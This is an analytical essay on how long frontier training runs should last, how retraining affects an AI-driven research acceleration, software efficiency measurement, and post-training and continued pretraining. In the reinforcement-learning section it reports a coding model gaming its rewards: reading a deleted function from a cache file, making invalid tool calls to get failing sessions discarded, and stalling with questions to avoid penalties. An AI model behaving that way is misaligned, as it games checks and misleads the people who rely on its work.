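Two of the theory's assumptions seem to be responsible. The theory assumes that hardware improves continuously, but new chips come out every one or two years, so postponing a run by a month usually brings no better hardware. In the more recent data in *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The theory also charges the full price of the chips to a single run, but real developers keep using them afterwards.

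The objection convincingly describes how developers make decisions, but it does less to weaken the case for the upper limit. Sevilla and colleagues had already argued that the limit does not depend on developers deliberately optimising the length of their runs. If many developers start runs at different times, the model released with the most compute in a given quarter will tend to come from the run that was closest to the best length. This argument concerns the few largest models at any time, and most of the 95 runs were much smaller. The post did repeat its tests on runs above 10^20 FLOP and found the same patterns, but that threshold is far too low to isolate the largest models, since Llama 3.1 405B used several hundred thousand times as much compute.

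The finding that longer runs got more computation per dollar also fits the theory if the theory sets only an upper limit on run length. When a run is much shorter than 1/g, lengthening it increases its effective compute almost in proportion. If the best length is 8.6 months, Llama 3.1 405B's run of about 67 days produced 54% of the effective compute that the same chips could have produced by the same date. On the same assumption, Microsoft AI's 21-day run produced only 20%.

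Real developers have other reasons to stop early. In a comment on the post, a member of Epoch AI wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold while hardware and software kept improving at their recent pace. In the theory, waiting to start costs nothing because the developer hasn't bought its chips yet, but a developer that already owns a cluster can use that time for experiments or for training another model.

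### A feedback loop on fixed chips

In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is roughly fixed, so hardware and budgets drop out of the formula, leaving only the growth of software efficiency. The most serious objections in the LessWrong post concern buying hardware, so they don't apply here.

Forethought considers a scenario in which software efficiency doubles every month once AI systems do all the research. It calls this about ten times the pace of early 2025, but it would be less than four times if Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain per year is right. With a doubling every month, the best length for a training run is 1 ÷ ln 2 = 1.44 months, or 44 days.

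| Growth of software efficiency | Best run length on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 10.9 months |
| Tenfold a year | 5.2 months |
| Doubling every month | 44 days |
| Doubling every two weeks | 20 days |

Training steps must run one after another, but 44 days leaves ample time for them, so the developer can shorten training to that length. If progress sped up from tenfold a year to a doubling every month, the best run on the same chips would use 3.6 times fewer FLOP. Less than two months of software progress at the new pace would make up for that.

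Forethought's scenario starts with a run of either 100 or 30 days. With monthly doublings, a 100-day run produces 63% of the effective compute of a 44-day run that ends on the same date, and a 30-day run produces 94%. A developer that kept using 100-day runs would therefore be about 20 days of software progress behind one that chose the best length.

Time spent after the run has a larger effect. If testing and preparing the release take a month, the best run length is still 44 days, but the run has to start a month earlier, with methods half as efficient. The model released on a given date then has half the effective compute.

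The deadline calculation gives the best model for a single day, but a developer whose models do its research needs a good model every day. Suppose it trains one model after another without a break. The methods in its newest model are one run length old when the model comes out and two run lengths old just before the next one replaces it, so on average they are one and a half run lengths old. To maximise the average logarithm of effective compute, which counts every doubling equally, the developer should train each model for 2/(3g) instead of 1/g. With monthly doublings, that is 29 days.

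### When g depends on the trained model

All these calculations treat g as given, assuming that what the developer trains doesn't affect the speed of research. Forethought instead assumes that the AI workforce's productivity rises in proportion to the effective compute used to train it, so g depends on which models have already finished training.

This makes a delay more harmful to progress. With a constant g, retraining leaves each model behind the newest methods by the same factor, and the growth rate of capability doesn't change. With feedback, delaying a model also slows research until it arrives, which leaves fewer discoveries to use in the next model. A developer would then have a reason to train for less than 1/g, since a slightly weaker model that is ready earlier can start improving its successor sooner.

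The best length also changes from one run to the next. If a new model sped up research by a quarter, the best length would fall from 44 days to 35, and the next run would have a fifth fewer FLOP. A developer can't know the exact length in advance, because it depends on how much the new model will help. But a moderate error in forecasting g would do little harm, because a run somewhat longer or shorter than the best length is only slightly worse.

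### When methods change during a run

The formula also assumes that a developer keeps the same methods from start to finish. Some commenters on the forum copy of *The longest training run* argued that developers could resume from a checkpoint with better methods or on better chips. One compared this to the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990. In 1998, when the project still had five years to go, Craig Venter founded a company to do the same work in two years with newer technology. The older project changed its approach in response, and both finished a first draft at about the same time.

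The best length depends on how much of the progress a developer can adopt this way. Let a be the growth rate of improvements that have to wait for a new run, and c the growth rate of those that can enter a current one. Maximising effective compute then gives

best length = ln(1 + c/a) ÷ c

which approaches 1/a when c is very small. If a monthly doubling consists of equal parts of both, so that each contributes a factor of about 1.41 a month, the best length rises from 44 days to two months. If nine tenths of the growth rate can enter a current run, it rises to 3.7 months. A developer that could adopt every improvement on existing weights would lose nothing by starting early, and the formula would set no limit at all.

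## Using efficiency gains to make each run shorter

When a developer's software becomes twice as efficient, the developer can train a model with twice the effective compute in the same time, or an equally capable model in half the time. It can also split a larger gain between the two. For example, an eightfold improvement is three doublings. If the developer uses two for capability and one for speed, it gets a model with four times the effective compute in half the time.

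### One more doubling

Forethought used this choice to estimate how much retraining slows an acceleration in AI progress. The estimate starts with n, the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of software research doubles. Better models speed up research, but the easiest discoveries run out, and n reflects both effects. Forethought puts n very roughly at five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

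With retraining included, each cycle of progress has a research step and a training step, and doubling the pace means halving the time both take. The n doublings in efficiency halve the research time by making the models more capable. They don't shorten training, because the developer uses them all for capability and each run still takes as many FLOP as before. One more doubling, used for speed, halves the training time. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle therefore takes n + 1 doublings.

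Suppose n is five, and a cycle consists of twelve months of research and three of training. After six doublings, with five used for capability and one to speed up training, research takes six months and training takes one and a half, so the cycle shrinks from 15 months to 7.5. If the developer had used all six for capability, research would take 5.2 months but training would still take three, for a total of 8.2. After twelve doublings, the difference is larger. The cycle takes 3.75 months with the first approach and 5.3 months with the second, in which training takes up more than half the cycle.

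| n | Doublings needed with retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 10 | 11 | 10% |

The delay is therefore small if progress would otherwise have accelerated gradually, and large if it would have accelerated very fast. In this model, retraining can slow an acceleration but can't stop it, because the pace still doubles eventually for any value of n.

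The percentages also apply to the length of the whole acceleration. Suppose software doubles once a month at first and n is five. Without retraining, the pace doubles after five months, again after another 2.5 months, and so on, so the total never exceeds ten months. With retraining, the intervals are six months, three months, and so on, and the total never exceeds twelve months. Both versions start at the same pace, which is reasonable if that pace comes from past progress, because past progress already includes the waits for training runs.

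Forethought assumes that research and training happen one after the other. In practice they overlap, so retraining slows progress less at first. With complete overlap, the cycle would take as long as its longer step. Twelve months of research could then shrink to three before a three-month training run limited the pace, and only after that would each doubling of the pace require n + 1.

The argument also assumes that a run with half the FLOP finishes in half the time, which requires keeping all the chips as busy on the smaller job as on the larger one. Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more if the chips can't be kept that busy, although pretraining runs that last months are still far from the limits on parallel training. Other steps have to get shorter too, because a month of testing before each release would add a month to every cycle, however efficient training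 became.

Finally, the argument assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up. Forethought's own simulations indicate that the delay would be larger if AI took over research suddenly, while runs still lasted three months.

### The sum of ever shorter runs

If each training run takes half as long as the one before, total training time stays limited however many generations of models are trained. When the first run takes 100 days, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. Each run uses half of the time remaining until day 200, so the total never exceeds 200 days. Seven runs take about 198 days and ten take just under 200. If every run took 100 days, seven would take 700 days and ten would take 1,000. Any research that doesn't overlap with training adds to the total in both cases.

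The total still has a limit if the runs shrink by less than half each time. If each run takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, the total approaches the first run's length divided by 1 − r. If the first run takes 100 days and each later run is a fifth shorter than the last, the total is at most 500 days. But the runs have to keep shrinking by a similar proportion. Runs of 100, 50, 33 and 25 days (100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on) also get shorter every time, yet their sum has no upper limit. Ten take 293 days and a hundred take 519.

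In practice, runs couldn't keep halving in length forever. The eighth would last 19 hours, and by then restarts and the fixed sequence of training steps could limit further shortening. If runs couldn't get shorter than five days, the first five would take 194 days and each later run would add five more.

The series also requires very large efficiency gains. If five of every six doublings in software efficiency go into capability, as in Forethought's median case, software must become 64 times as efficient for each halving of the run. The fourth run, at 12.5 days, would need software about 260,000 times as efficient as the first run's, and the seventh would need software about 70 billion times as efficient. Nobody knows whether so much improvement is possible. A developer could get to short runs sooner by putting more of its gains into speed. If all the gains went into speed, six halvings would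 need only a 64-fold gain, but the models wouldn't improve, so research would not speed up.

### What developers have done with their gains

Developers of frontier models have mostly used efficiency gains to make models more capable rather than to shorten runs. The length of the largest runs grew about 1.4-fold a year up to 2025, even as software efficiency grew threefold a year or more and clusters also grew. As of November 2026, outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months, according to the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026).

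Efficiency gains could instead have made training runs much shorter. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the same chips could have trained an equally capable model in three or four days. Magic's roughly fiftyfold saving in FLOP would likewise cut a 100-day run to two days on the same cluster.

A company competing to offer the best model gains little from one that only matches a model from three years ago. Most runs have also been much shorter than the length that would produce the best model by a given deadline, so making them longer improved the models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, even OpenAI's cut in training compute for GPT-5 was aimed at capability, because the company was concentrating on post-training a smaller model.

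Past behaviour is only weak evidence about what developers would do during a rapid acceleration. Forethought's argument requires them to use one in six efficiency doublings to shorten runs, and only as research speeds up. This is consistent with the deadline calculation, in which the best run length halves when progress becomes twice as fast. But the trend makes it likely that runs will still be long when AI systems first take over the research, unless developers shorten them in advance.

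### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, measures how far software can shorten a run when the target and hardware stay the same. Entrants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. The contest started from code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trained a copy of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, in the equivalent of 45 minutes.

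*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the record's history up to October 2025, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) continues it to 6.7 seconds.

| Date | Time |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds |
| October 2026, before Brunborg | 39.9 seconds |
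| October 2026, Brunborg | 6.7 seconds |

The time fell about 400-fold in two and a half years, or roughly elevenfold a year. Without Brunborg's result, the average is between five- and sixfold a year. The record improved fifteenfold in the first year, then stayed near three minutes for about six months.

Most improvements were small. In one stretch of Brunborg's list, 29 improvements cut the record from 214 seconds to 132. The median improvement saved 1.2% and the largest 7.6%. Removing one of the network's layers saved 0.5%, and increasing the batch size during training saved 2%. A newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the calculations, saved 2.4%.

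Some of these changes reduce the amount of calculation, while others only make the chips do it faster. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used AI coding agents to estimate the training FLOP of successive record holders. The estimated FLOP fell about as fast as training time, so faster use of the hardware seems to have played a fairly minor part. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to shorten large runs, because better use of the chips has a more obvious limit than reducing FLOP does.

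Brunborg's method instead gives the model hints retrieved using n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive tokens. It cut the time sixfold, more than all the earlier improvements since the start of 2025 combined. Hints like these can make the next token easier to predict without making the network itself more capable. A large model has already learned most common sequences, so it may also gain much less from the hints.

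The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the rest of the record. The first entrants could speed up a basic program with methods that other researchers had already developed, whereas a company's code for a large run has been tuned for years. But some of the contest's ideas work in large models. The Muon optimizer came out of the speedrun, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train its model Kimi K2.

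### AI agents in the speedrun

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 19 of the improvements that people had already found. Each task gave the agent the previous record's code and sometimes a hint, which ranged from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper. By 2026, agents were setting new records.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports two weeks of work by two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They competed on a separate track that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer, a few other settings and how the weights are initialized. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents ran about 10,000 trials and used about 14,000 chip-hours to achieve this 2% reduction.

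People then improved on that result. In Prime Intellect's later comparison of models, Fable 5's best result was 2,726 steps. The comparison implies a human record of about 2,600 steps, 13% below the human record that the agents beat in May.

On the main track, research by AI systems at the company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026, according to a post by Yiping Wang that appeared on Backlist, a site that ranks links. This 3% improvement is larger than most on Brunborg's list but far smaller than Brunborg's own.

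Prime Intellect's trials averaged 1.4 chip-hours, while a single run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 26 million. Automated researchers could not test thousands of ideas at full size, so they would have to find improvements on small models and rely on those improvements carrying over to large ones.

### What measured efficiency includes

Software efficiency is difficult to measure, and several researchers think the usual figures include gains that would not shorten a run at all.

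Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, disputes Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, thinks that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Sparse models account for two- or threefold of that improvement. At 30% a year, a developer relying on better algorithms alone would need more than two and a half years to halve the length of a run.

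Part of the disagreement concerns gains that depend on scale. Byrnes draws on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most of the measured progress came from two changes whose advantage grows with the size of the run. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. If a developer had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then trained larger models each year without changing anything else, its models would have pulled further and further ahead of LSTMs trained with the same compute. Epoch AI's method would count this as algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm had stayed the same.

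A developer can't use an efficiency gain that depends on scale to shorten a run, because the gain disappears when the run gets smaller. In the experiments that Ho cites, the transformer's advantage roughly quadrupled as compute rose thirtyfold. If that relationship held more widely, training with five times as much compute would roughly double the advantage, but a developer that returned to the smaller run to save time would lose that doubling. Historical rates of efficiency improvement may therefore overstate how quickly runs could shrink.

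Better use of the chips can shorten a run, but utilization can't exceed 100%. Meta reached 41% with Llama 3.1 405B, so perfect utilization would have made that run about 2.4 times as fast. Microsoft AI's run, at 20%, could have been at most five times as fast. Byrnes also suspects that developers count some of this work twice. If utilization falls from 60% to 40% when a company buys more chips, and engineers bring it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But the fix only lets the new chips work as well as the old ones did. With a fixed stock of chips, utilization wouldn't have fallen, so there would have been no gain to record.

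Better data is the most promising source of shorter runs, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. Newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The gains were largely independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, a little less than a doubling each year.

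Byrnes reaches a similar split by a different method. Karpathy's program nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, roughly 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost to train seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests, as plausible guesses rather than measurements, that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, data a factor of 8, learning algorithms a factor of 5 and better use of the hardware a factor of 2.5. The last three, which are the software factors, multiply to 100, again slightly less than a doubling each year.

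Patel and Han think the gain from data may be smaller in large models. A small model has little capacity for poor text, while a large one can learn from almost any text, and strict selection leaves too little text for a long run. Their largest test run was also millions of times smaller than a frontier run.

They also argue that counting FLOP undervalues work on models, because the main benefit of that work was to make larger runs possible. Some changes to the network kept training stable at greater scale, and others saved memory. Such improvements let a developer use more compute but don't help it train last year's model faster, so they don't offer a choice between a stronger model and a shorter run.

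Automation might speed up progress on data in particular. Patel and Han mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. The supply of text could limit this, though, unless synthetic data (text written by AI models) works as well as human-written text.

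These disputes also affect the n + 1 argument, because Forethought estimated n from measurements of how software progress has responded to research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI think the evidence in this whole debate is shakier than most people realise, and call for experiments to improve it. If n were two instead of five, the single extra doubling would add 50% to the total instead of 20%.

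### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki released a graph of the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, and proposed loss as a common measure of progress. Frontier developers rarely publish such measurements. To calculate the loss, OpenAI takes the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as the loss.

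OpenAI tested every model on the same part of its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 of these models and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the right token rises by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and 17% a year at the later one.

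The graph plots loss against date, so it does not show how much of the fall in loss came from better software and how much from added compute. Raschka would like it redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If a newer model reached the same loss as an older one with a quarter of the FLOP, software efficiency would have risen fourfold by that measure.

gw thinks the sudden change of slope can be explained without faster research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 with a model known internally as Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described that model as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, then quickly increased the size of its runs because it already had far more chips than its earlier models had used. This seems at least as likely as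 a sudden jump in the efficiency of new methods, and both could be true.

The flat part of the graph is just as relevant to shorter runs. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. If OpenAI's methods improved during that time, it may have used the gains to reach a similar loss with less computation, which would be the closest frontier example of the "equal model" choice. This need not have made the runs shorter, since OpenAI could have used fewer chips or moved them to post-training. The graph doesn't show the FLOP or length of any run, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI used less computation or shortened its runs.

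There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test data was small. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

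Models with equal pretraining loss can differ in capability. Kaplan calls loss a good tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but it doesn't measure what the model learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A developer that used every pretraining efficiency gain to shorten its runs could therefore still release stronger models if its post-training kept improving.

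Pachocki's wider proposal would push developers towards that choice. He suggests that they agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. A developer could then use a better pretraining method to reach the permitted loss sooner or more cheaply, but not to go below it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit but warns that unused methods would accumulate while it was in force. If the limit ended or a developer broke it, a developer could catch up very quickly, with little new research beyond a training run that used those methods.

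## Improving a model without a new pretraining run

A developer that can't wait for a new pretraining run can train its existing model further. It can do more post-training, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or continue pretraining by giving the model more text to predict. All three methods change the weights but normally not the network's size or design. The compute they require ranges from less than a ten-thousandth to several times the amount used to train the base model.

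### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with answers that a person or another model has written. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that the model usually learns only from the answer tokens. Fine-tuning works well for changing how a model responds, such as the format of its answers or when it calls a tool, but less well for teaching it a lot of new knowledge.

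The training itself is quick. A set of 100,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each contains a billion tokens. DeepSeek's V3 model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.788 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). At the same speed, a billion tokens would take about 190 chip-hours, or less than an hour on 256 chips. Writing and checking the examples takes much longer, unless AI systems do that too.

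### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them. DeepSeek built more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts to train V3.2, its December 2025 model, as an agent (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025).

Training tasks become too easy as a model improves. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that its model Composer came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one kind of task, Cursor deletes a feature from a working program and has the model write it again, then uses the program's tests to check the result. This training needs supervision because the model can find shortcuts. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover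 cache file.

The share of compute that goes into this stage varies widely. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for V3.2's post-training as for its pretraining. Ten percent of V3's chip-hours would occupy 2,000 chips for about six days, if the sequence of updates allowed the chips to stay busy. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. A Cursor vice president said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the final model's compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training, which included continued pretraining, therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model. For Composer 2.5, the newsletter article *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%, or nearly six times the base model's compute.

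Reusing a base model saves only the time spent pretraining it, so the saving depends on these proportions. When post-training takes a tenth as much computation as pretraining, a model built from scratch takes eleven times as much as one built on an existing base. With Composer 2's proportions, it takes only a third more. Transformer reported in 2025 that post-training had for a time given gains comparable to those of pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost, but that its cost was catching up. Epoch AI researchers thought post-training compute couldn't keep growing at that pace for much more than a year.

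A developer can also keep updating a model that is already in use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests for deterioration, and releases the result. In a comparison on live users, this training raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%.

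Those improvements are modest, and live rewards caused new problems. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model made an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. The cycle also depends on users responding quickly. Most currently respond to an edit within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours before anyone looks at the result, which would make feedback less frequent.

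### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining can give a model much more new knowledge. Cursor began training Composer 2 this way, on a large dataset of mostly code. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one long phase with sequences of 32,000 tokens, a shorter phase with sequences of up to 256,000, and a brief round of fine-tuning. Each doubling of the training lowered the loss on Cursor's own code by about the same amount.

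Cursor also tested whether continued pretraining helps the reinforcement learning that follows. It took copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and gave each a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining, followed by an identical run of reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. So at least in coding, the gains from the two methods seem to build on each other.

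DeepSeek made V3.2 by training a checkpoint of the previous version, V3.1-Terminus, on another 943.7 billion tokens, mainly to adapt it to a form of attention (the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones) that needs less compute. That is 6.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3. At V3's training speed, 2,000 chips would need 58 days for the original run and less than four for the addition. The addition's share of compute was probably somewhat different, since the added text came in sequences of 128,000 tokens, which take more compute per token.

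### Raising the learning rate and replaying old data

Most pretraining runs end with a very low learning rate so that the weights settle, but at that rate a model learns little from new data. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) therefore studied raising the rate again, or "re-warming" the model, as an alternative to retraining from scratch whenever a better dataset appeared.

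Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, examined the method with models of 405 million parameters and new datasets of more than 200 billion tokens. Raising the learning rate and lowering it again made the models learn more from the new data and forget more of the old, because a higher rate moves the weights further and the loss on new text does not penalise a change that makes the model worse on old text. They also proposed "infinite" schedules, which avoid raising the rate again. The developer keeps training one copy of the model at a constant, fairly high rate, and lowers the rate only on a branch it wants to release.

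The main remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new. If replay makes up a share r of the tokens, the run needs 1 ÷ (1 − r) times as many tokens to cover the same new data, so 25% replay lengthens the run by a third and 50% replay doubles it. One concern in the 2023 work was that replay might take too much compute over a long series of updates. But even a lot of replay takes much less compute than retraining. To add a trillion new tokens to a model trained on 15 trillion, a developer using 50% replay would train on two trillion tokens, while starting again with all the data would take 16 trillion.

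In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), models of several sizes learned from English web text, then French, then German. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, had an average loss over the three datasets of 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%. The smallest, with 99 million, had losses of 3.23, 2.86 and 2.65. Replay lowered the loss at both sizes, and most of the larger model's improvement came from the first 25%.

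More recent methods try to use replay only where it helps. *Replay on Demand* (2026) compares the model's current loss on old examples with its loss before the update, and replays more when the loss has risen. This greatly reduced forgetting on tests of four capabilities, compared with no replay. But the method can only react to forgetting that shows up in the replay examples, so if the developer has no examples of some skill, the model may lose it without triggering any replay.

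A developer that builds on someone else's open model often doesn't have the original training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model itself can take its place. When a model with 2 million parameters learned four simple tasks in succession, including adding numbers and reversing digits, replaying self-generated text eliminated forgetting. In a test on ordinary language, the best method penalised the model for changing its predictions on replayed text, and it worked with both real and self-generated text. The experiment that eliminated forgetting used a tiny model and trivial tasks, so a frontier model may well need more than this.

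DeepSeek largely avoided the problem. Its additional training used the same data mixture as an earlier stage, so little new material could displace the old. It also used a learning rate of only 7.3 millionths for the existing weights, compared with a thousandth for the new component during its warm-up. V3.2 is therefore strong evidence that a developer can alter a large model cheaply, but weaker evidence that the model can absorb a lot of new knowledge as cheaply.

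### Releases that share a base model

Developers of closed models disclose little about how often successive releases share a base model.

Google has made the most direct statements about whether its new models build on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that Gemini 3.1 Pro "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". This most naturally means that Google trained Gemini 3 Pro's weights further, but that is an inference. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) uses the same phrase for a cheaper and faster model, which probably has a smaller network, so "based on" may also include models that learned from Gemini 3 Pro's outputs.

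For OpenAI, the best evidence comes from the press. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* lists five earlier releases in the GPT-5 series, all within a year. If the headline is right, none of the five had a fully retrained base. The word "fully" does not rule out continued pretraining, and the five may not all have used the same weights. Some outside observers have guessed from prices and hardware that a new base arrived before GPT-5.5. But Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 is consistent with GPT-5 having an older base, as is the nearly equal pretraining loss of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

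| Releases | Base model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | V3 for both | Raschka's account |
| DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus and V3.2 | V3.2 continues from a V3.1-Terminus checkpoint | developer's statement |
| Composer 2 and 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 for both | developer's statement |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | probably shared | inference from developer's statement |
| GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 | no fully retrained base | press report |

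The first row comes from *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, where Raschka explains that DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by giving V3 more post-training.

### How large the gains were

The gains between such releases can be large. DeepSeek offers the clearest comparison. In September 2025 it released an experimental version of V3.2 with the new attention but the old post-training strategy, and that version performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus. The final V3.2 had the same architecture but more post-training, and it performed comparably to GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks. A variant that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning, with a smaller penalty for long answers, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Almost all of the improvement in capability since V3.1-Terminus seems to have come from post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have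 similar pretraining loss but very different capability scores, which suggests that post-training made most of the difference there too.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's latest releases relied on new pretraining. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The two models came out only about two months apart, which suggests more post-training on the same base, but OpenAI could have started preparing a new base long before. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's own performance to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

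Some of the biggest jumps do seem to have come with new base models. One candidate is GPT-5.5, which Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies as Spud, the model with which OpenAI is thought to have solved its problems in scaling up pretraining. Another is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads its score off Anthropic's graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later, a gain that had previously taken around six months. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was back on the old trend.

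Leaked information described Mythos as part of a new tier of models larger than Opus, and Ryan Greenblatt speculated that more or better pretraining was largely responsible for the improvement. Anthropic credits human research but has kept the details private. It hasn't said which of its models share a base, so the comparison with Opus 4.7 is consistent with a bigger base explaining the improvement but doesn't establish it.

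Even so, the OpenAI case is strong evidence that some progress doesn't have to wait for a new pretraining run. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If The Next Web is right, OpenAI released no fully retrained base in the 14 months between them, yet its models improved a great deal. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year for a GPT-5 with much more pretraining, but under pressure from competitors it chose to release a better reasoning model sooner.

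### What further training can't easily change

Forgetting gets harder to manage as updates accumulate. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning, because a model that learns them in separate stages tends to forget the earlier ones. A developer that wants to add one new skill may therefore have to repeat training on the old ones, which makes the update larger.

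A network can also become worse at learning after long training, a problem called loss of plasticity. There is little evidence about this problem in large language models. In the experiments with English, French and German, larger models adapted best when training combined replay with Reptile, a method that favours weight changes that help on many batches at once. But those models went through only two changes of language, and a model updated dozens of times might behave differently. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 with several times the compute of the original run, and the model was still improving, which is mildly reassuring.

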